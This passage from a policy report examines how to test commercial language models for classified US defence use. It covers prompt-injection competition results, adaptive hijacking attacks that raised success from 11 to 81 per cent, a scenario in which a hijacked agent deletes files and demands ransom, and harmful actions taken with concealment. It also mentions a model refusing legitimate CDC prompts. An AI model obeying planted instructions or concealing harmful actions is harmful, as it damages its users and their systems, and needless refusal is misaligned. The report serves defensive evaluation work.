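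The paper's co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but this is less worrying because the tests found weaknesses in their companies' models. The models tested are now several versions old, so the rates are of limited use to a buyer. The design is more useful because it shows how much each detail of a test affects the result.

| What a usable report must state | What the competition did | Why it matters |
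|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Named 13 models and ran most with extended reasoning switched off | In a later rerun of selected attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 35 per cent with it off |
| Safeguards | Asked vendors to switch off their filters | A filter might have stopped some of the attacks |
| Attackers' access | Showed them the conversation so far and the action to aim for | Real attackers usually know less |
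| Number of attempts | Counted 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging | The success rate is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions |
| Scoring rule | Usually required both harm and concealment | Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate |

An official missing any of these details could easily be wrong by a factor of two or four. Safeguards can matter even more. In UK AISI's simulations with Astra, omitting an explicit ban from the instructions made attacks on outside targets about thirty times as common.

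The 2026 competition used different scenarios from the 2025 one and usually required concealment as well as harm, so the fall from 27.1 per cent to single-digit rates does not establish that models became much safer. Some of the fall may reflect a real improvement in safety, but comparing the rates does not show how much.

### What a clean test proves

Even if a developer reports that its testers planted 300 hostile instructions and the model obeyed none, the model may still fail occasionally. Accreditors can use elementary statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often.

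If the model fails each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. If the true failure rate were any higher, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

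After 300 clean attempts, the upper bound on the rate is 1 per cent. The testers would need about 30,000 clean attempts to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A chatbot used across the department might handle ten million prompts, and the table applies the bounds to that number.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in ten million prompts |
|---|---|---|
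| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The last column gives an upper bound on failures, and the true number could be zero. It assumes that every prompt brings in a hostile document like those in the test. If only one prompt in a thousand did, ten million prompts would contain 10,000 attacks. The upper bound would then be 100 failures if the test had 300 attempts without a failure, and one failure if it had 30,000. But the adversary decides how many hostile documents there are, so an official has no firm basis for using the lower figures.

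A single failure raises the bound considerably, to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1.6 per cent. A developer who found that failure, corrected it and published only a clean rerun of the same 300 attempts would mislead readers, because the correction might work for those instructions and few others. The official should ask for the results of every round.

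Testers can also easily overstate how many of their attempts are independent. If they try 30 different instructions ten times each, and the model always responds to a given instruction in the same way, their 300 attempts amount to only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The competition's organisers removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but near-copies of a successful attack remained.

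### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to attempts drawn from the same source as those in the test. A real attacker looks for attempts that work and uses those, so the bound can fail completely even when the arithmetic is correct.

CAISI measured the size of this effect in work published in January 2025. It tested an agent based on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with prewritten hijacking attacks. The new version resisted these attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against this model, using one random group of tasks for development and another for scoring so that they could not tailor an attack to the scored tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

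A developer who had run only the published attacks could have reported the 11 per cent in good faith. Running more of the same attacks would have made that figure more precise, but it would not have brought it closer to 81 per cent.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three workplaces, which they were not designed for. This matters for classified networks because an adversary who cannot see or practise on the headquarters' chatbot may be able to buy access to the public version of the same model and practise on that, or even use a different model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Keeping the application secret therefore gives only limited protection when the model inside it is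 on public sale.

Attackers can also repeat an attack that fails. CAISI took five harmful tasks with an average attack success rate of 57 per cent, and when it made each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each try, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some evidently kept failing, which is a further reason to doubt that repeated attempts are independent.

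Repeated attempts help an attacker even against a strong model. If Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent applied independently to each of 100 hostile documents, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The chance is probably lower for an archive, because the participants, unlike someone planting documents in an archive, could see the conversation they were attacking. It is higher if the adversary has already found a working attack and puts it in all 100 documents.

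An average can also hide the failures that matter most. The mildest of CAISI's five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The ransom attack seldom worked, but an official would worry about it far more than about the email. A usable report gives a separate rate for each kind of harm.

### Tests that do not resemble the work

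The bound also fails when the test documents differ from those in the archive. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts on agents using tools and 2.51 per cent on agents writing code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios because these came from real working sessions and so resembled the models' training data. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two groups also differed in other ways. If it is right, a model might resist attacks less well when processing intelligence reports, whose format and abbreviations are rare in its training data.

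For agents using tools, the 95 per cent range is only 4.68 to 4.96 per cent because there were so many attempts. That range covers only chance variation within the competition. It does not include the uncertainty of applying results from simulated shopping and healthcare tools to a Secret archive.

To make tests more like the work models would do, DoD's AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a crowdsourced exercise on using language models to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, and they used invented cases to protect patients' privacy. They compared three models and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025).

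Clinicians can recognise a dangerous omission that an AI company's staff might miss in a summary, and intelligence analysts could do the same for the headquarters' chatbot. But the published results are almost unusable as evidence for an authorisation. DoD withheld the names of the models and did not give the number of attempts in its announcement. Eight hundred findings would be 10 per cent of 8,000 attempts but 1 per cent of 80,000. The exercise was mainly a trial of the method, and DoD planned to use the results to produce benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and a playbook for other parts of the department. The datasets and playbook would be more useful to an authorising official than the count of findings.

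### When a developer's report can be reused

A developer's red-team report is most useful when it contains failures. If the model obeyed planted instructions in the developer's test, and the headquarters is installing the same weights, the official should assume the model can do the same there until someone shows that an added safeguard prevents it. Paying a second team to rediscover the problem would add little. A clean result is much less informative about the headquarters' system, because its relevance depends on the attacks, safeguards and documents all being similar.

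Reports can also help an agency choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and that more capable models were not always safer. If a model did badly in a well-run comparison, an agency could reasonably reject it without retesting. To use a report this way, the official needs the five details in the table above, proof that the delivered weights match the tested ones, and an independent check of a sample of the records, as in SA-11(3).

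Someone has to repeat the attacks on the deployed configuration if any of these things has changed:

- the weights, for instance because the developer tuned the model to refuse less;
- the filters and monitors around the model;
- the standing instructions;
- the tools the model can use, or the files it can open;
- the kind of documents it reads.

Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, attributes an episode in which xAI's model Grok praised Hitler to a change the company had made to the model's standing instructions. The headquarters will write its own standing instructions, so the developer cannot have tested the model with them.

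On this list, nearly every classified deployment needs some new testing. That seems right, but testers could begin with the attacks that succeeded in the developer's tests, run them through the screens and search tool that analysts use, and then spend most of their time adapting them. Dziemian and colleagues have published their test software and given the full set of attacks to CAISI, so a government team should be able to get recent material without relying on the company selling the model. The testers would need clearances, and their logs would need the same classification as the reports they contain. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise recommends that DoD adopt adversarial testing before deployment and a benchmarking programme that goes beyond vendor-led pilots.

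Even a good team is unlikely to make 30,000 varied attempts on one headquarters' chatbot, and no number of attempts would rule out an attack that nobody had thought of. The official therefore has good reason to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent may do and keep untrusted text away from the decisions that control it. If the chatbot cannot send messages, delete files or open reports that the analyst is not allowed to read, a planted instruction can still spoil a summary but do little else. Penetration testers can check those limits directly, whatever the model does with the text.

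## Tests run by government

A government tester has no product to sell, so its results avoid the conflict of interest in a developer's own tests. Its tests may still measure something other than what the authorising official needs to know. US officials can test a commercial model before its release, when an agency is deciding whether to accept it, and when its intended users try it in realistic conditions. Testers get the best access to the model before release, but the later tests are much closer to the analysts' work.

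### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the agent-hijacking tests, has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026.

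The agreements are voluntary. They cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often provide CAISI with versions of a model that have their safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

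By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The number of models may be smaller, because testers can evaluate one model several times. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or the tests, so an authorising official would have to ask what CAISI found about a particular model.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, such as its evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, and asked the White House to let it continue. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* confirms that publication has stopped. It adds that CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head, and has a budget of $10 million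 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office.

Officials inside government may lose little when CAISI doesn't publish its results, since it can still share them privately. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen, and critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute unwelcome findings. An authorising official would therefore want the test records as well as CAISI's conclusions.

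### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up government tests of one kind of ability, attacking computer systems. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified benchmarking process for it and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

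Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The final order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

A company that stays out of the programme can still have its model designated. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the government does not have to tell developers the results, and quotes the policy analyst Christopher Koopman, who complains that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the designation.

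The "covered" designation would give an authorising official a reason to restrict a model's tools more tightly. If a planted instruction took control of the headquarters' chatbot, a model that was very good at finding software flaws could do more damage inside the Secret network than a weaker one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work for DoD, have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could also be good candidates to test models for authorising officials.

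### Whether the benchmarks were ready, and who took part

The order gave the agencies 60 days to develop the benchmarks and the voluntary framework, so both were due on 1 August 2026. By 3 August a White House official had confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met the deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The unclassified framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed the resulting uncertainty.

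It is less clear whether the NSA could run the benchmarks by then. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't name any participating companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational.

Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who takes part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The available information comes from a few public statements and leaks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the handling of GPT-5.6, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covers the September releases.

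| Model | What is publicly known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | In June OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for the government, then limited the first release at the government's request | Center for American Progress |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted it for review | CBS News |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic gave US bodies access for testing, but not UK AISI | ITPro |
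| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House reportedly asked the companies to keep them from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them | ITPro, citing Politico |

OpenAI's talks about GPT-5.6 took place before the framework was finished, and the reports on Anthropic's models and the two smaller GPT-6 models don't identify the programme that tested them. Astra is the only model in the table that a company has publicly said it submitted after the framework was in place. In his statement, Altman didn't say which benchmarks the government ran or how Astra performed.

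Some commentators doubt that participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls the government placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June were a warning to other companies to cooperate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points to export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. Pressure on companies would get more models tested, which would help an authorising official, but it wouldn't make the tests more relevant to a chatbot.

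In August the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion particularly affects isolated networks, because open-weight models are easy to install there and are therefore some of the most convenient candidates. But an agency can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission as soon as the weights are released.

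Defense One lists three things that NSA "access" to a model can mean: use through the company's own service, a copy inside a government environment, and access for security testing. Only the second resembles the headquarters' installation.

### What an attacker needs and what an analyst needs

A test of what a model could do for an attacker is designed to find the most it can achieve, but an analyst is more interested in what the model usually does.

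Suppose a model finds a working way into a server on one attempt in ten. An attacker can try each suggestion on the server and ask again if it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so a tester would have good reason to call the model dangerous. If the model also wrote an accurate summary only one time in ten, no analyst would want it, because analysts usually ask once and can't recognise a wrong summary without reading the original report.

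Conversely, a model that cannot break into computer systems might still summarise reports very well, so a low score on the NSA's benchmarks would not be a reason to reject it for use at the headquarters.

The chemistry benchmark DualChem is a public example of a misuse test. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions intended to measure how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The 30 or so models Scale tested were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. A summariser that was wrong a third of the time would be useless to the headquarters, but the same model might considerably help a patient novice who could check its answers.

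Misuse tests also differ from ordinary use in their conditions. CAISI often tests models without their safeguards, because a determined attacker may bypass them. The headquarters would use a version with some safeguards in place, and might have more trouble with unnecessary refusals than with dangerous answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from such results outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in the same article that results vary more as testers move from a model alone to whole systems and groups of agents.

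NIST has a separate programme to test how well AI performs, which is closer to what an analyst needs. But its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). None of these is a good substitute for intelligence reporting.

Tests before release can still contribute to an authorisation. Results on hacking ability belong in the system's risk assessment, and CAISI's work on planted instructions is relevant to the system's security. The framework due under section 1533 may also give DoD a formal way to use such assessments. DoD allows itself 30 days to deploy a new model. If a government test ends before release, the authorising official can have the results on the first day, when hardly any other independent evidence exists.

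### Acceptance tests by the department

A buyer runs an acceptance test to find out whether a product does its intended job. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), White House officials were discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. The order the President signed in June gives the Pentagon no such general role. The order's NSA benchmarks cover cyber capability, and each department must still decide for itself whether a model suits its tasks.

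DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes much of the department's guidance on this. In December 2024 it released a toolkit to help project teams identify the risks of a particular use of generative AI and decide how to reduce them. A completed toolkit would show an authorising official that the headquarters had thought about false summaries, but it would contain an error rate only if somebody had also run a test.

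In 2024 CDAO hired Scale AI to develop ways of evaluating language models for military use. The plan relied on "holdout" data, meaning questions and approved answers that developers never see and so cannot train their models on. This would be much better evidence than a public benchmark that models may have memorised. Scale's independence is open to question, because Meta, which makes language models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025. If CDAO compared Meta's models with a competitor's, it would be sensible to have somebody else check the scoring.

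The department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models. DoD does not appear to have published the benchmarks or any model's scores, so it is unclear exactly what the benchmarks measure. If they resemble the department's later guidance on "unbiased" AI, they mostly measure truthfulness and political neutrality.

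Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the intelligence agencies' rules for written analysis, is a better starting point for a test than political neutrality, because a summary can be politically neutral and still report falsely that the convoy crossed the bridge. The directive requires objectivity too, but it also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, and separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume. The convoy summary clearly fails to explain uncertainty.

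The headquarters could build an acceptance test from these rules. It might take 400 reports from its archive, chosen at random within each type so that both intercepted messages and captured papers appear. The chatbot would summarise each report through the screens analysts normally use. Two analysts would then compare each summary with the original, without seeing each other's marks, and a third would settle disagreements. They would keep a separate record of errors that could change a decision.

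If 12 of the 400 summaries had a serious error, the rate would be 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. The authorising official would also need to know how often analysts make comparable mistakes when they summarise reports under the same time pressure, because the chatbot's error rate could be better or much worse than theirs.

This kind of test could fit within DoD's 30-day target. If each comparison took half an hour, marking by two analysts would take 400 hours in all, or 40 hours each for a team of ten, plus time to prepare the reports and settle disagreements. A small office that cannot spare ten analysts for a week would find this harder, which is a reason to let several headquarters share a test where their reports and tasks are similar.

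No rule makes an acceptance test part of the standard authorisation package, but the official can still ask for one and base conditions on the results. For example, if the chatbot did much worse at summarising intercepted messages than routine reports, the official could allow it to summarise only the reports. In the intelligence agencies, the testing standards required by section 6603 could eventually make such requests routine. An acceptance test is the only government test discussed so far that would give the official an error rate for the task the chatbot will perform.

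### What section 4171 requires

The strictest American rules on who may test a military system are in section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. In this field test, typical military users try the system under realistic combat conditions to find out whether it is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan beforehand and report on the results.

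The statute bars employees of the contractor for the system under test from helping to conduct the required operational test, except to the extent that the department plans for those employees to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. It also bars the Director from hiring advisers who helped to develop, produce or test the same system for the department, unless the Director finds in writing that there are enough safeguards to keep their advice impartial.

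An operational assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not satisfy the requirement. The simulated-office tests in developers' system cards would therefore not satisfy it even if a government employee had run them.

The headquarters' chatbot almost certainly falls outside section 4171. The testing requirement applies to major (generally very expensive) defence acquisition programmes that buy weapon systems. A subscription to a commercial model is a service, and it has no low-rate production stage at which testing could delay it. The legal definition of a major programme also excludes highly sensitive classified programmes, so a project's secrecy can exempt it from the rule. The section does not apply to agencies outside DoD, such as the CIA.

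The answer changes if a contractor builds the same model into a major weapon system. The operational test would then cover the model, because soldiers would be using it as part of the system. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the AI company's own staff. They work for a supplier, and the statute refers to the contractor "for the system being tested", which most naturally means the prime contractor. But the purpose of the rule favours excluding them too. If they would support the model during combat, the exception might let them take part in the test in that role.

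The Director can bring other programmes under the office's oversight even if they fall below the usual cost threshold. A language model used across the whole department could be a reasonable candidate, but the Director is unlikely to select a chatbot used by a single headquarters.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order cut its government staff by about half and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

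The cuts left in place section 4171 and the services' own test organisations, which run most operational tests. The Director's office provides a second opinion on whether those tests are adequate. With half the staff, it has less time for systems that Congress has not required it to examine, which include most commercial AI services.

The office had also recently published guidance that takes specialist staff to apply. DoD Manual 5000.101, of December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department followed it in February 2025 with a guidebook on developmental testing, the earlier tests that engineers use to find and fix faults. Both documents cover the performance of the whole system, including its users, and recognise that an AI system may need more testing as it changes. A programme office could use their methods for a chatbot even where no statute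 requires an operational test.

The headquarters might, for instance, give 20 analysts a day's reports and a deadline, and let half of them use the chatbot. Evaluators would compare the two groups' written assessments and check whether the analysts who used the chatbot had caught its mistakes, which the 400-report exercise does not test. A 3 per cent error rate may be harmless if analysts notice the errors, but the chatbot's fluent prose may make them stop checking, which could be dangerous.

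### Field use as a test

The January 2026 strategy instead favours getting models to users quickly and judging them by use in the field and user feedback. There is a good case for this, because no test designer can predict everything that analysts will ask, and a model used for real work has fewer clues that it is being tested. Use also produces evidence quickly. If 200 analysts each ask for four summaries a day, the chatbot will write 4,000 in a five-day week, ten times as many as the acceptance test examined.

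Speed also matters because companies replace their models every few months, and by the time a long test ends, the headquarters may no longer want the version tested. Meanwhile, analysts continue to read reports by hand and miss some of them, so a formal test that takes a year can do harm that its results don't show.

The weakness in the argument is that ordinary use doesn't provide correct answers to compare the summaries with. Suppose 120 of those 4,000 weekly summaries, or 3 per cent, contain a serious error. If analysts check one summary in ten against the original report and complain about every error they find, the headquarters will receive about 12 complaints a week. Dividing complaints by summaries would then give an error rate of 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. The estimate would fall further as analysts came to trust the chatbot and checked less, even if the chatbot had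 not improved.

User satisfaction has the same problem. Analysts can judge whether a summary is clear, quick and convenient, but they can't judge its accuracy without doing the work the chatbot was meant to save them. User feedback is probably least likely to reveal planted instructions, because an adversary would design the attack so that users didn't notice it.

Field use also exposes people to errors before anyone has measured them. This is hardest to defend when staff read the model's summaries aloud in a targeting meeting, because the first evidence of a serious fault could be a strike on the wrong place. An official also can't use evidence from the field to justify the first authorisation, because ordinary use begins only after it is signed.

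The two approaches can be combined. The official could sign an interim authorisation to test and let a small group of analysts try the chatbot on current reports while still doing the work by hand. Each week the headquarters would draw 100 summaries at random and have someone check them against the originals. After four weeks it would have 400 checked summaries, as many as in the acceptance test, all from real requests. If the error rate was tolerable, the official could authorise ordinary use with conditions, including the weekly check.

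## The record of commercial models on classified networks

Commercial language models have run on American classified networks since 2024, but most of the evidence used to approve them is secret. The public record consists of company announcements, press reports and court filings. These often don't make clear whether a company has agreed to supply a model, engineers have installed it, or an official has authorised its use, though these steps can be months apart.

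### GPT-4 on Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. The service was running, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it, so the 18 months cover Microsoft's engineering work but not the government's review.

### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

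In November 2024 Anthropic announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on classified networks at Impact Level 6 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, on Amazon's cloud. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Anthropic was for some time the only company among those first chosen for GenAI.mil, DoD's general AI portal, that also had models in classified work.

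Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. GPT-4 reached classified networks earlier, so the claim holds only if that deployment is credited to Microsoft, which ran the service, rather than to OpenAI.

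The fullest account of Claude's approvals is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. DoD's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. A facility clearance concerns whether a company can be trusted with secrets, so it is not evidence of how well Claude summarises a report. In June 2025 DoD and the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, authorised Claude for unclassified data up to Impact Level 5. A month later DoD's AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

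None of these decisions authorised Claude on a classified network. That decision was presumably up to the officials responsible for Palantir's platform and the systems built on it, but their names, the authorisation boundary and the date are not public.

According to the order, whenever Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, DoD and the cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving it for operational use. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real work, and compared its behaviour with model baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluations. This description comes from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute it. The testing is a good indication that DoD wanted more than the developer's evaluations before it used Claude on its systems. The order does not give the scores or the error rate that DoD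 was prepared to accept.

DoD had good reason to run its own tests, because Claude Gov, the variant it began using in March 2025, differs from the public model. The public model's safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful use, while Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The difference also affects ordinary work. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

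### The exclusion of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 DoD and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. DoD demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the demand, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

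A designation of this kind is a decision about a supplier, and DoD made it outside the authorisation process. An authorising official can withdraw authorisation from a system that they think has become too risky. Hegseth instead used two procurement laws that let the Secretary keep a company's products out of sensitive systems if the Secretary finds in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available.

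The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained nothing about DoD's ability to test each model, or about why such tests would miss the dangers Michael described. On 5 March DoD's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

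The President's order also took the decision away from authorising officials elsewhere. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorise a Claude model on the ground that its use was now prohibited, so the quality of the evidence in the request cannot have affected the outcome.

Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might disable its model, or change the model's behaviour, in the middle of a war. He wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested DoD call the company in real time whenever the department wanted an exception to a restriction. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

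Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news article, reports that he put the case more simply on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and that DoD's supply chain is full of weapons developers. He described the restrictions more broadly than the court did, which mentions only the two that Anthropic refused to drop.

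Amodei defended both restrictions, arguing that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where the law still permits it. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help DoD move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter a model once DoD has deployed it.

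Anthropic based its argument about reliability on its own training and testing of Claude, which it told DoD was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare. An authorising official would normally welcome such a candid report and could make the same limit a condition of authorisation. But an official can lift a condition when circumstances change, whereas a limit in a contract stays until the company agrees to remove it. A military has good reason to want the power to lift such limits itself. The courts had to decide whether a company that withholds that power is a supply chain risk or merely an unsuitable supplier.

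### Two courts and two answers

The designations rest on different statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she found that the rest of their case amounted to a lack of trust in a company that had criticised the government. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process.

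The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the designation under this act on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they thought DoD had reasonably feared losing functions it needed.

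In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It was reluctant to manage how DoD obtains AI during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* summarises Anthropic's argument that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not ruled on the request. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018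 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic's warning about other contractors has some merit. OpenAI also trains refusals into its models, so the majority's reading could in principle cover it, though a Secretary would still have to find that the risk justified excluding OpenAI. A developer that wants defence contracts may now hesitate to tell DoD that its model is unfit for some use. If so, authorising officials would lose some of the most useful evidence a developer can give them.

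As of late November, DoD could exclude Claude under the act that the D.C. Circuit considered, while Judge Lin's ruling against the other designation and the wider bans still stood. No test result could get Claude onto a defence network while the surviving designation lasts. A win for Anthropic would not in itself put Claude back, because DoD could still choose other suppliers, as Judge Lin acknowledged, and each new system using Claude would need its own authorisation.

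### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with SpaceX (which had merged with Grok's maker, xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* said that the companies would provide resources to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7.

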